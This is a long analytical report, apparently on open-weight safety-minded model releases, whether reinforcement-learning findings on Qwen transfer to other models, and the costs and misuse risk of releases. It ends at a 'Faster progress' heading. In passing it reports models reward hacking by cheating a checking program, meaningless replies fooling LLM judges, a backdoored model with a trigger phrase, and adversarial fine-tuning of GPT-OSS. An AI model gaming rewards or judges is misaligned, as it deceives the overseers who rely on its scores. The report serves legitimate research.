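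It is much less clear that people chose the GPT-OSS models for their reasoning text. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), for instance, is about making GPT-OSS run faster, which would be just as useful if OpenAI had trained the reasoning text to look harmless. Users also can't confirm from the weights that OpenAI avoided this training, so they have to trust its account. Anyone who trains the model further can undo OpenAI's choice by adding the penalty it left out.

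### Deep Ignorance

In August 2025, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute released the Deep Ignorance models, which they had built to test whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might be dangerous, then ran a classifier on the flagged documents to decide which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

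The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered version for comparison. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. The team tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They resisted this far better than models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. This is probably because those methods mostly teach a model not to use knowledge it still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material from scratch.

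The protection is limited because a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool that can find it. The experiments also provide little evidence about much larger models, which might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

The Deep Ignorance models have some of Pythia's advantages. They are ordinary transformers, so existing tools work on them, and researchers can compare filtered and unfiltered versions that are otherwise alike. This makes them useful for studying what models know and how they forget. Nobody seems to have counted how many outside studies use them.

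### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a start-up, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. Interpretability researchers usually look for readable features in a model after training it, but Steerling has them built in. Before the model predicts a word, most of the information passes through a layer of concepts. About 33,000 of these have names that people or other models supplied during training, and the model learned roughly 100,000 more on its own. A separate channel carries information the concepts don't capture.

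A user can therefore see how much each concept contributed to a word, and weaken or strengthen a concept while the model is generating text. Guide Labs also offers a way to trace output back to the training data. The quality of the explanations depends on how much passes through the remaining channel and on whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Independent tests of both would be useful.

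Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data. By the company's account, it is somewhat less capable than the best models of its size, but the loss in capability is much smaller than that of weight-sparse transformers. Steerling's base model is also unusual in that it can revise a span of text instead of always writing one word at a time, so many existing tools would need new code to handle it.

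### Why the two groups did differently

| Design | Quality compared with an ordinary transformer | Sizes | Existing research tools | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV | About equal to Pythia | 169M to 14B | Few at first | Volunteers and EleutherAI |
| Mamba | Equal at small sizes, but poor at looking things up | 130M to 2.8B | Few at first | Two academics |
| Nemotron mixed models | Equal or better, in Nvidia's tests | 8B to 550B | Partial support | Nvidia |
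| Qwen mixed models | Better, in Alibaba's test | 4B to 397B, among others | Partial support | Alibaba |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Far worse for the same computing | Very small | A viewer from the makers | OpenAI |
| GPT-OSS | No known penalty | 20B and 120B | Good support | OpenAI |
| Deep Ignorance | No loss seen outside the filtered subject | 6.9B | Good support | EleutherAI and a UK government institute |
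| Steerling-8B | Somewhat worse, by its maker's figures | 8B | Mainly the maker's own | A start-up |

Quality separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table. Mamba had very little tool support and no large sponsor at first, but it offered equal quality with less compute, and sponsors followed. Weight-sparse transformers were released by OpenAI, yet they became popular only among a small group of specialists.

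Offering a range of sizes seems to help once a design has been shown to work. Deep Ignorance and Steerling each come in only one size, so researchers can't use them to study how an effect changes with model size. Being able to do this is one of Pythia's main attractions. Two or three smaller versions would make either release more useful and would cost much less than the original model.

These cases give no evidence that a safety motive deters people. GPT-OSS and Deep Ignorance changed only the training and lost little ability, while sparse weights and Steerling's concepts require more of their users. Any general rule is tentative, since there are only four safety-led releases to compare.

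### Failure or lack of time

By October 2026, the safety-led releases were much younger than Mamba, which was almost three years old. GPT-OSS and Deep Ignorance were 14 months old, the weight-sparse models 11 months and Steerling eight months, so a fair comparison has to look at what each design had achieved at the same age.

Within about six months of Mamba's release, other groups had built mixed models with more than 7 billion parameters, and Nvidia had finished its own test at 8 billion. No one is known to have built a weight-sparse model near that size, although the design has been public for nearly twice that long. This is unlikely to change unless someone finds a way to train such models with much less compute.

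The Deep Ignorance models may become less useful over time. They will be weaker each year relative to new models, and people who want to study safeguards on capable systems will need filtered versions of those newer models. The filtering method does not have this problem, because a developer can apply it to any training data. It is too early to judge Steerling. A good sign would be a second version that matched ordinary models of its size, or a few studies by outside researchers who had found its concepts reliable.

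### Using a model without adopting its feature

People who release a model to spread a design usually care more about one feature than about the model itself. Counting the model's users can therefore be misleading about how far that feature has spread.

| Release | People use the model when they | People adopt the feature when they |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | examine OpenAI's circuits | train new models with sparse weights |
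| GPT-OSS | fine-tune it or make it faster | monitor its reasoning, or leave another model's reasoning unpenalised |
| Deep Ignorance | compare its filtered and unfiltered versions | filter the data for a new model |
| Steerling-8B | generate text with it | build readable concepts into another model |

The original Mamba models had few users compared with Llama or Qwen, but other developers adopted Mamba's layers in their own models. GPT-OSS has been downloaded millions of times, but there is so far no published evidence that its release persuaded another developer to leave reasoning text unpenalised during training.

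Even when a feature spreads, the release may not be the reason. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models days before Deep Ignorance appeared. It said it had filtered dangerous biological and chemical material out of their training data, using filters it had already built for GPT-4o. A developer that filters its data today might have learned from either release or from its own earlier work. Showing that Deep Ignorance made a difference would require finding a developer that began filtering, or changed how it filtered, after the paper appeared and gave the experiments as a reason.

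## Controlled experiments: whether findings on one model hold for others

If a safety group's release did become a research default, the resulting findings would be useful only if they also held for other models, especially the closed ones that leading developers sell. Several striking results from training experiments with Qwen, the current general default, turned out to depend heavily on the model, although some facts about models' internals do seem to hold across families.

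### Training with checkable answers

The results about training came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind most open reasoning models. In GRPO, the usual version, each step works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software calculates each answer's advantage: (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
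4. The software adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

If the program instead assigns each reward by coin toss, a right answer is as likely to have a negative advantage as a positive one. There is then no obvious reason for the model to get better at mathematics.

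### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
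| That same common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Correct rewards raised scores by only 7.7 points more than random ones did. Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the flawed rewards, but the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

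They also retested two published training methods that need almost no correct answers. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and the other trains it on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families.

Another clue came from AIME, a yearly mathematics contest. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after all of these models had finished training on text, correct rewards clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

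### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. Before the extra training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with each flawed reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. When the researchers encouraged code reasoning directly, through the prompt or the reward, scores also rose.

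The habit can't be the whole explanation. If both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, the habit's rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, not 21.4.

It is also unclear why random rewards would strengthen a model's existing habits. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, say 20%, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative advantage can still lower it. A token that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, but one that starts at 90% never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training on random rewards favours whatever the model already tends to do.

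*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to the summary in Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. It proposes instead that a strong model makes fewer mistakes, so random rewards have fewer mistakes to reinforce.

### Memorised test problems

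Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem exactly.

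This is strong evidence of memorisation, since mathematical ability doesn't help with guessing the exact wording of a question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorisation also explained the gains by writing a program that generates new arithmetic problems and training Qwen on those. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

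*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That may be true, but it doesn't address the completion test results, which concern the problems used for scoring.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tried to locate memorized answers inside the model. They copied activations from a Qwen model trained with flawed rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the right answers. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units in those layers. Llama showed no such pattern, while the newer Qwen3-8B completed test problems from memory much as Qwen2.5-Math did. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

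Yan and colleagues assumed that the model had memorised a problem if it got the problem wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have learned to solve some of those problems without memorising them, so the layers the team found may do more than retrieve stored answers.

One such reason is that Qwen's starting score was too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat format makes the untrained model do much worse, and that much of the apparent gain from training only returns it to the level it reaches without that format. Shao and colleagues' project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. A researcher who compared only the scores before and after training could easily mistake this recovery for learning.

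### Existing ability

Memorisation does not explain every case. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama on questions that neither model could complete from memory. They judged how strong each model already was by giving it several attempts at a problem and counting a success if any attempt was right. By this measure, both models were strong on Operation, a set of reasoning problems, and weak on BBH, a collection of multi-step tasks.

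| Test and model | Before training | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Operation, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| BBH, Qwen2.5 7B | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| BBH, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |

Random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama on Operation and harmed both on BBH. Llama's gain on Operation shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen or to memorised problems. On this account, Qwen looked special because most researchers tested it on mathematics, its strongest subject.

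The rule has exceptions. Qwen was weak at a set of logic puzzles, but random rewards still raised its score on them from 1.5% to 10.2%. With correct rewards, the score rose to 42.6%. Correct rewards also improved both models on every test.

### What OLMo's checkpoints added

Qwen and Llama differ in their training data, training methods and many smaller details, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training and another from shortly afterwards, when the Allen Institute for AI had switched to a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. The later checkpoint had been trained on only about 0.1% more text.

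They recorded answers from both checkpoints, assigned random rewards, and trained each checkpoint on each set of answers. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs on newly generated arithmetic problems.

| Source of the answers | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

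In each row, the two checkpoints learned from identical answers with identical rewards, yet the later one gained much more. Both had the same number of mistakes rewarded by chance, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* cannot account for the difference. Memorisation cannot account for it either, because the test problems were new.

Mao and colleagues then trained checkpoints from across OLMo 2's history in the ordinary way, with each model generating its own answers. Even correct rewards hardly helped the early checkpoints. By the end of the main training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Just after the change of data, random rewards added 26.8 points.

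Luck played a large part in that last average. Four of the eight runs ended at 59% or higher, and they produced nearly all of the gain. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. A few runs from a single checkpoint could therefore show a large gain, little effect or a loss. This variation may be why Wu, Zhang and colleagues saw no reliable gain on their own new problems.

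Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so training must have changed how it used abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of writing out answers.

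The choice of training problems matters too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics problems and reproduced the gains. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model's score barely rose on one mathematics test and fell on another. Random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut an OLMo 3 model's score on school arithmetic from 86% to about 32%, but hardly changed its general knowledge. The mathematics and chat sets differed in size as well as variety, so it is hard to say which caused the different results.

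Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed studies published up to September 2026, still consider the cause of the gains contested. Memorisation and a poor starting prompt probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not the gains on new problems, where the model's state before the extra training seems to matter most.

### The cost of relying on one family

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use Qwen. A researcher who tested a new reward only with Qwen on MATH-500 could report a gain of 20 points without knowing that assigning rewards at random would have raised the score as much. Many papers could then reach the same wrong conclusion about other models.

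Some of the affected questions concern safety. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating the checking program instead of solving the problem. The researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two models, both Qwen, began to cheat and got worse at the real task. The others, including Llama 3.1 8B, cheated little or not at all. The danger would have looked more general than it was if the researchers had tested only Qwen, and they might have missed it if they had tested only Llama.

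In another case, open and closed models shared a weakness, but it was much worse in the open ones. Some developers use a language model to judge another model's answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, meaningless replies, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, fooled the open models Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B an average of 80.6% and 66.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and 6.0% for its o1. Experiments on the open models correctly identified the problem but would have overstated it for OpenAI's closed ones.

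Open weights were enough for researchers to find that something was wrong with the Qwen results. Anyone could run the same training on Llama, and the completion test needs only a working copy of each model. But Alibaba has not published Qwen's training text, so nobody outside the company can check directly whether the test problems are in it. Shao and colleagues included OLMo partly because they hoped its open data would help later researchers find the source of such behaviour. Mao and colleagues have since used OLMo's checkpoints to show how this response develops in that model, but they have not shown that it developed the same way in Qwen.

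A fully open model can therefore be useful without becoming the default. If many papers use it as their second model, researchers can catch errors they would miss by testing only the default. This is a more modest aim for a small non-profit than displacing Qwen, and it is becoming easier to reach as more papers test several model families.

### Steering directions

Findings about what models represent seem to carry over better than findings about how they respond to training. One example is steering, in which researchers add a list of numbers, called a steering direction, to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more requests. Activations usually differ in length and arrangement between models, so a direction from one model cannot simply be added to another.

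Researchers get round this by learning a conversion. They collect matching lists of numbers from both models, such as their activations on the same text. If aᵢ comes from model A and bᵢ from model B, the simplest conversion is the table of weights W that minimises

Σ ‖W·aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

A direction v found in model A then becomes W·v in model B.

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) describe two sets of experiments with such conversions. In one, Oozeer and colleagues started from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained to misbehave whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. They found a direction that suppressed the misbehaviour and converted that direction for use in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama with the same flaw. The trigger then worked less than 5% of the time in these larger models, down from almost every time. Directions found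 in the larger models themselves did only about two percentage points better.

Lee and colleagues moved seven directions from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as directions found in the larger model itself. They also used a direction from one GPT-2 model to reduce toxic language in a larger one.

These results are encouraging, but Oozeer also co-wrote the paper that reports them as evidence for its policy. Upadhyay and colleagues describe Llama as having a different architecture from Qwen, although both are transformers. The experiments therefore support transfer between model families, but not between architectures.

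### Similar geometry in 23 models

A conversion can work only if two models organise their activations in similar ways. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) tested this on 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from six families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Pythia.

Hu and colleagues put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and then into sentences that drew attention to one aspect of the word, such as the feelings it evokes. Changing the sentence shifts the word's activations, and they asked whether words that shift in similar ways in one model also do so in another. They used the pattern of similarities in one model to predict the shifts of held-out words in a second model, and the predictions were clearly better than chance.

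More capable models resembled each other more closely. When Hu and colleagues compared the other models with the largest Qwen, similarity correlated at 0.78 with the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but at only 0.31 with size, and the correlation with size could be due to chance. Better training data could explain both high scores and similar activations.

The models are more similar than chance would predict, but they are far from identical. No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in how words shifted, so adding one direction to every word is only an approximation. All 23 models are transformers, which leaves open whether the similarity comes from learning the same language or from sharing an architecture.

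### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI tested whether three methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, which keep a running state in place of attention. They steered the models' behaviour, read provisional predictions from intermediate layers, and looked for signs that a model trained to give false answers still represented the true ones. Most of the methods worked, and some improved when the researchers also used the running state.

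This makes sense because Mamba and RWKV also pass a list of numbers from layer to layer, which is what these methods work on. Methods that trace which earlier words a model attends to have no direct equivalent in these two models.

A method that works on two architectures can still give different answers on each. Researchers who find a direction for refusal in a transformer can use the same procedure to look for one in Mamba, but they have to find it again and check what it does. The tests therefore help a group that wants people to study an unfamiliar design, since researchers would not have to start from nothing. They give much less assurance that findings about that design will hold for transformers.

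### The proposal for analog models

Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to use similarities between models to open up research on closed systems. Any company that releases a leading model would also have to release a small "analog" of it. The analog would

- have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the large model
- use the same training data and objectives and a closely matching architecture
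- learn partly by distillation, which means training it to imitate the large model's outputs
- come out within one to three months of the large model, under a permissive licence

The company would publish the analog's weights, its training scripts or equivalent documentation, and a general description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory after that, with fines for companies that did not comply. Upadhyay and colleagues expect each analog to cost little compared with the large model.

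The proposal rests on the claim that methods and findings from a small model reliably transfer to the large one. The spurious-reward experiments give this some support, because models within a family tended to respond alike. Both general Qwen2.5 models improved with most flawed rewards, while both OLMo models changed little. Shao and colleagues think this is because models in a family share training data. If so, an analog should be a better guide to a closed model than Llama or Qwen.

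But the largest size difference in the steering experiments was eightfold, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, while the proposal's analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than their originals. Hu and colleagues also found that less capable models resembled their reference model less, which adds to the doubt about whether findings on an analog would hold for its original.

Outsiders also could not convert a steering direction themselves, because learning the conversion requires numbers from inside both models, and only the company has access to the large one. The company would have to do the conversion and report the outcome, but the proposal's release terms do not require this.

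Experiments on further training are the hardest to justify running on an analog. OLMo's two checkpoints had the same size and architecture and nearly the same training, yet responded very differently to the same rewards. An analog would differ from its original in size and in part of its training method, so there is little reason to expect the two to respond alike. Shao and colleagues also found that smaller models benefited less from random rewards, so an analog might not show a problem that the large model has.

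The required release would not include checkpoints or the training text either. Researchers who found something odd in an analog would, like those who studied Qwen, be able to see the effect but not trace its cause.

Existing open models could test the premise more fairly before anyone makes it law. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is about 2% as large as the 405-billion-parameter one, a ratio within the proposed range. Researchers can already change the larger model's activations through the shared service NDIF. They could choose 20 published findings on the small model, predict which would hold for the large one, and then test how many do.

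### Which findings carry over

| Kind of finding | Other sizes | Other families | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concepts relate to one another inside a model | Yes, more closely among capable models | Yes, in six families | Unknown |
| A steering direction, after conversion | Yes, up to eight times larger | Yes, from Qwen to Llama | Unknown |
| A general method of analysis | Usually | Usually, once the software supports them | Often, unless it needs attention |
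| Correct rewards improve a model | Usually, if it has some ability to begin with | Yes, for Qwen, Llama and OLMo | Unknown |
| The effect of a flawed reward | Weaker in smaller models | No | Unknown |
| How often a model cheats or can be fooled | Varies | Varies widely | Unknown |

The unknown entries matter most to a group that favours a particular architecture. A design that changes only the training data or the rewards can still use a transformer, and there is at least some evidence that findings transfer between transformers. Results from a state-space model would need to be checked on a transformer before anyone applied them to current systems. The model's developers could make that check much easier by also training a transformer on the same data in the same order and releasing both models' checkpoints.

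## Costs: money, misuse, faster progress and stranded work

Training a matching transformer alongside a favoured design roughly doubles the computing that a release needs. Whether a small group can afford this depends on the size of the models and the amount of training text. The financial cost is the easiest to estimate because several developers have published their GPU-hours. It is much harder to quantify the harm from misuse, the effects of faster AI progress, or the loss from research on a design that nobody ends up building.

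### What training costs

Ettinger and colleagues priced Olmo 3 at $2 per GPU-hour. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, assumes €2 per hour, mostly on A100s, so $2 is also a fair rate for Pythia, whose makers used that older chip. The table applies the $2 rate to the final training runs of three releases.

| Release | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, one copy of all eight sizes | 136,070 (A100) | $272,000 |
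| Pythia, both copies | 272,140 (A100) | $544,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7-billion reasoning model | 256,559 (H100) | $513,000 |
| Olmo 3, 32-billion reasoning model | 1,217,473 (H100) | $2.43 million |
| Deep Ignorance, one 6.9-billion model | 15,632 (H100) | $31,000 |

The Olmo figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). The larger one is below Ettinger and colleagues' figure of $2.75 million because theirs includes every day the cluster was in use, including time lost to crashes and repeated runs with different settings. The Pythia figures also look about right. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training the models with 25 different random starting points would cost about $10 million, or $400,000 per run.

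Most of the difference in cost between the two models with about 7 billion parameters comes from the amount of training text. Olmo was trained on about 6 trillion tokens and the Deep Ignorance model on 550 billion. A group that wants to study a design, and doesn't need to compete on general knowledge, can save a lot of money by training on less text.

Very small models cost even less to train. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens takes 233 GPU-hours. That would cost under $500 at the same price. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on gaming GPUs for less than $5,090.

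These costs cover only the runs that worked. Morrison and colleagues also counted the failed runs, tests of different settings and data experiments that led up to Olmo 3. The total was 8.34 million GPU-hours, or $16.7 million at $2 an hour, and the final runs made up 18% of it. Reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU-hours, nearly all for development. The team used another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to generate training data.

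The smaller project had a similar gap. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that all its pretraining runs came under a $476,000 computing contract, about 15 times the cost of one finished model in the table. Some of that money paid for the other released models, so the experiments cost less than the ratio suggests. Still, a group that budgets only for its final run will probably run out of money.

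Changing GPU prices make the cost more uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 by mid-October 2026. At those prices, one Deep Ignorance model would cost between $27,000 and $43,000.

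The evidence on computing costs is strong because the developers measured or calculated the computing hours from their own runs. None of these figures includes salaries, which for a small release could easily exceed the cost of the GPUs.

### Checking the $92,759 estimate

Upadhyay and colleagues want leading companies to release small analogs of their closed models. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759. This includes 5,700 GPU-hours for training, 1,000 for distillation and 700 for safety training, plus $1,813 for hosting.

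The estimate uses a high price and a low number of hours. The price is $12.29 per GPU-hour, Amazon's standard rate when the estimate was written. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists prepaid H100s from Amazon at $5.97. At $2 an hour, the estimate would fall to about $16,600.

But 5,700 hours is not enough for much training. The estimate cites *JetMoE* (Shen and colleagues, 2024), which used 30,000 H100-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters, only about a quarter of which are active on each token. The table scales up the two releases above to an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

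| Training text | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 550 billion tokens, as for Deep Ignorance | 18,100 | $36,000 |
| 6 trillion tokens, as for Olmo 3 | 268,000 | $536,000 |
| 36 trillion tokens, six times as much | 1.6 million | $3.2 million |

The proposal requires the analog to be trained on the same data as the large model, and Ettinger and colleagues say that Qwen 3 was trained on about six times as much text as Olmo 3. $92,759 is therefore more than enough for a lightly trained research model, but an analog that met the proposal's terms could cost 30 times as much.

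This weakens the estimate more than the proposal. Upadhyay and colleagues put the analog at 0.1% of the cost of training a leading model, which implies that the leading model costs about $100 million to train. Even at $3.2 million, the analog would cost about 3% of that, which a large company could afford but most non-profits could not.

### Upkeep

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia twice to fix problems in the first public version. Some of its models used a different batch size, the two largest used a different learning-rate schedule, and there were no checkpoints from the earliest steps. If both versions took the same number of GPU-hours, retraining doubled the bill. The first version probably took more, because the team had not yet added faster attention code. Retraining also produced the early checkpoints that still draw researchers to Pythia. The team kept the old models online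 so that others could repeat earlier experiments on them.

The cost of hosting files depends on demand. The analog estimate includes hosting for 20 terabytes of downloads over three years. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, so 20 terabytes would cover only 1,250 downloads. A group can avoid most of this cost by hosting its files on Hugging Face, but then it depends on the site's owner.

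Someone also has to answer questions, fix faults and adapt the release to new versions of other people's software. Developers rarely publish what this support costs them, but assuming it takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it would cost $50,000 a year. TransformerLens sought $30,000 for the rest of 2025, which suggests that a popular library can survive on less, at least for a while, if people volunteer their time.

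New versions are the largest cost for anyone who wants their model to be researchers' general default. Alibaba released three major versions of Qwen in 17 months. Three versions at Olmo 3's development cost would need about $50 million of GPU time. Pythia's makers avoided this cost, which would not be possible for a model that people choose for its ability.

### Marginal risk

People can use a downloaded model for fraud, hacking or help with weapons. But they may already have other models, search engines and textbooks, so the harm to count against a release is only what it adds:

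marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 100 people attempt a crime each year, and five succeed with the tools they already have. If a new model raises this to six, its marginal effect is one more successful crime a year, even if all six criminals used it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studies of misuse should make this comparison. They concluded that the research at the time was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

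A small increase in risk can still matter if nobody can undo it. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model, block abusive customers or filter its answers. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot remove the old one. O'Brien and colleagues note that users can also change an open model however they like. Safeguards added after the main training to make a model refuse dangerous requests generally fail within a few hundred steps of further training, although filtering the training data beforehand holds up much longer.

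Some proposed safeguards are weaker than they sound. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest guidelines that require filters on an analog's output. A filter works while the developer runs the model, but a user who runs it privately can leave the filter out. Upadhyay and colleagues also propose a delay of up to three months, which is more useful because the company can test the analog before anyone else has it.

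### OpenAI's test of GPT-OSS

Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, rather than only removing its refusals. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges in a programming environment.

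They then compared the altered model with closed and open ones. It did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but did not move far beyond them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is the right kind of comparison, and more demanding than asking an unaltered model to misbehave. However, OpenAI was using its own danger threshold to judge a product it wanted to release. The tests also covered only the training methods that OpenAI knew and could afford in 2025, and anyone who finds a better method later will still be able to use it on the released weights.

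Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. If ten developers in turn release models that each make some attack 2% more likely to succeed, every release looks harmless, but together they raise the chance of success by 22%.

Even good tests of dangerous knowledge are indirect. One public test uses multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is not itself dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models only the answer options, and all three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. A high score may therefore come partly from clues in the wording. A model that can answer the questions may still be little help to someone in a laboratory.

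### Small suites and general defaults

O'Brien and colleagues, citing studies from 2024, wrote that open models tended to trail closed ones by six to 12 months. The gap had not closed by September 2026. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, higher than the other open models in the comparison. The index measures general ability, so the difference of about 12 points can't be converted directly into months or into how much more dangerous one model is than the other.

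The delay gives some time to prepare, but not much. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. If open models are also a year behind in this ability, some should have reached a similar level by 2026. Closed models come with monitoring and filters, so an open model can add risk even when it is no more capable than a closed one.

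Small research suites are far below this level. The Pythia models are weak by current standards, and OpenAI's weight-sparse models handle only Python code. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once their unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biology test, where guessing would give 25%. That was enough to measure what filtering removed, and they did not try to match the best models of that size. Releasing another model of this kind should add very little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download a much better one.

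A group that wants its model to become the general default has to match or beat the best available models, and a model that beats them gives people something they could not get before. The same improvement that persuades a researcher to switch from Qwen may also appeal to a criminal. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data can partly prevent this, but not for abilities such as programming, which are useful for both research and attacks.

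### Faster progress

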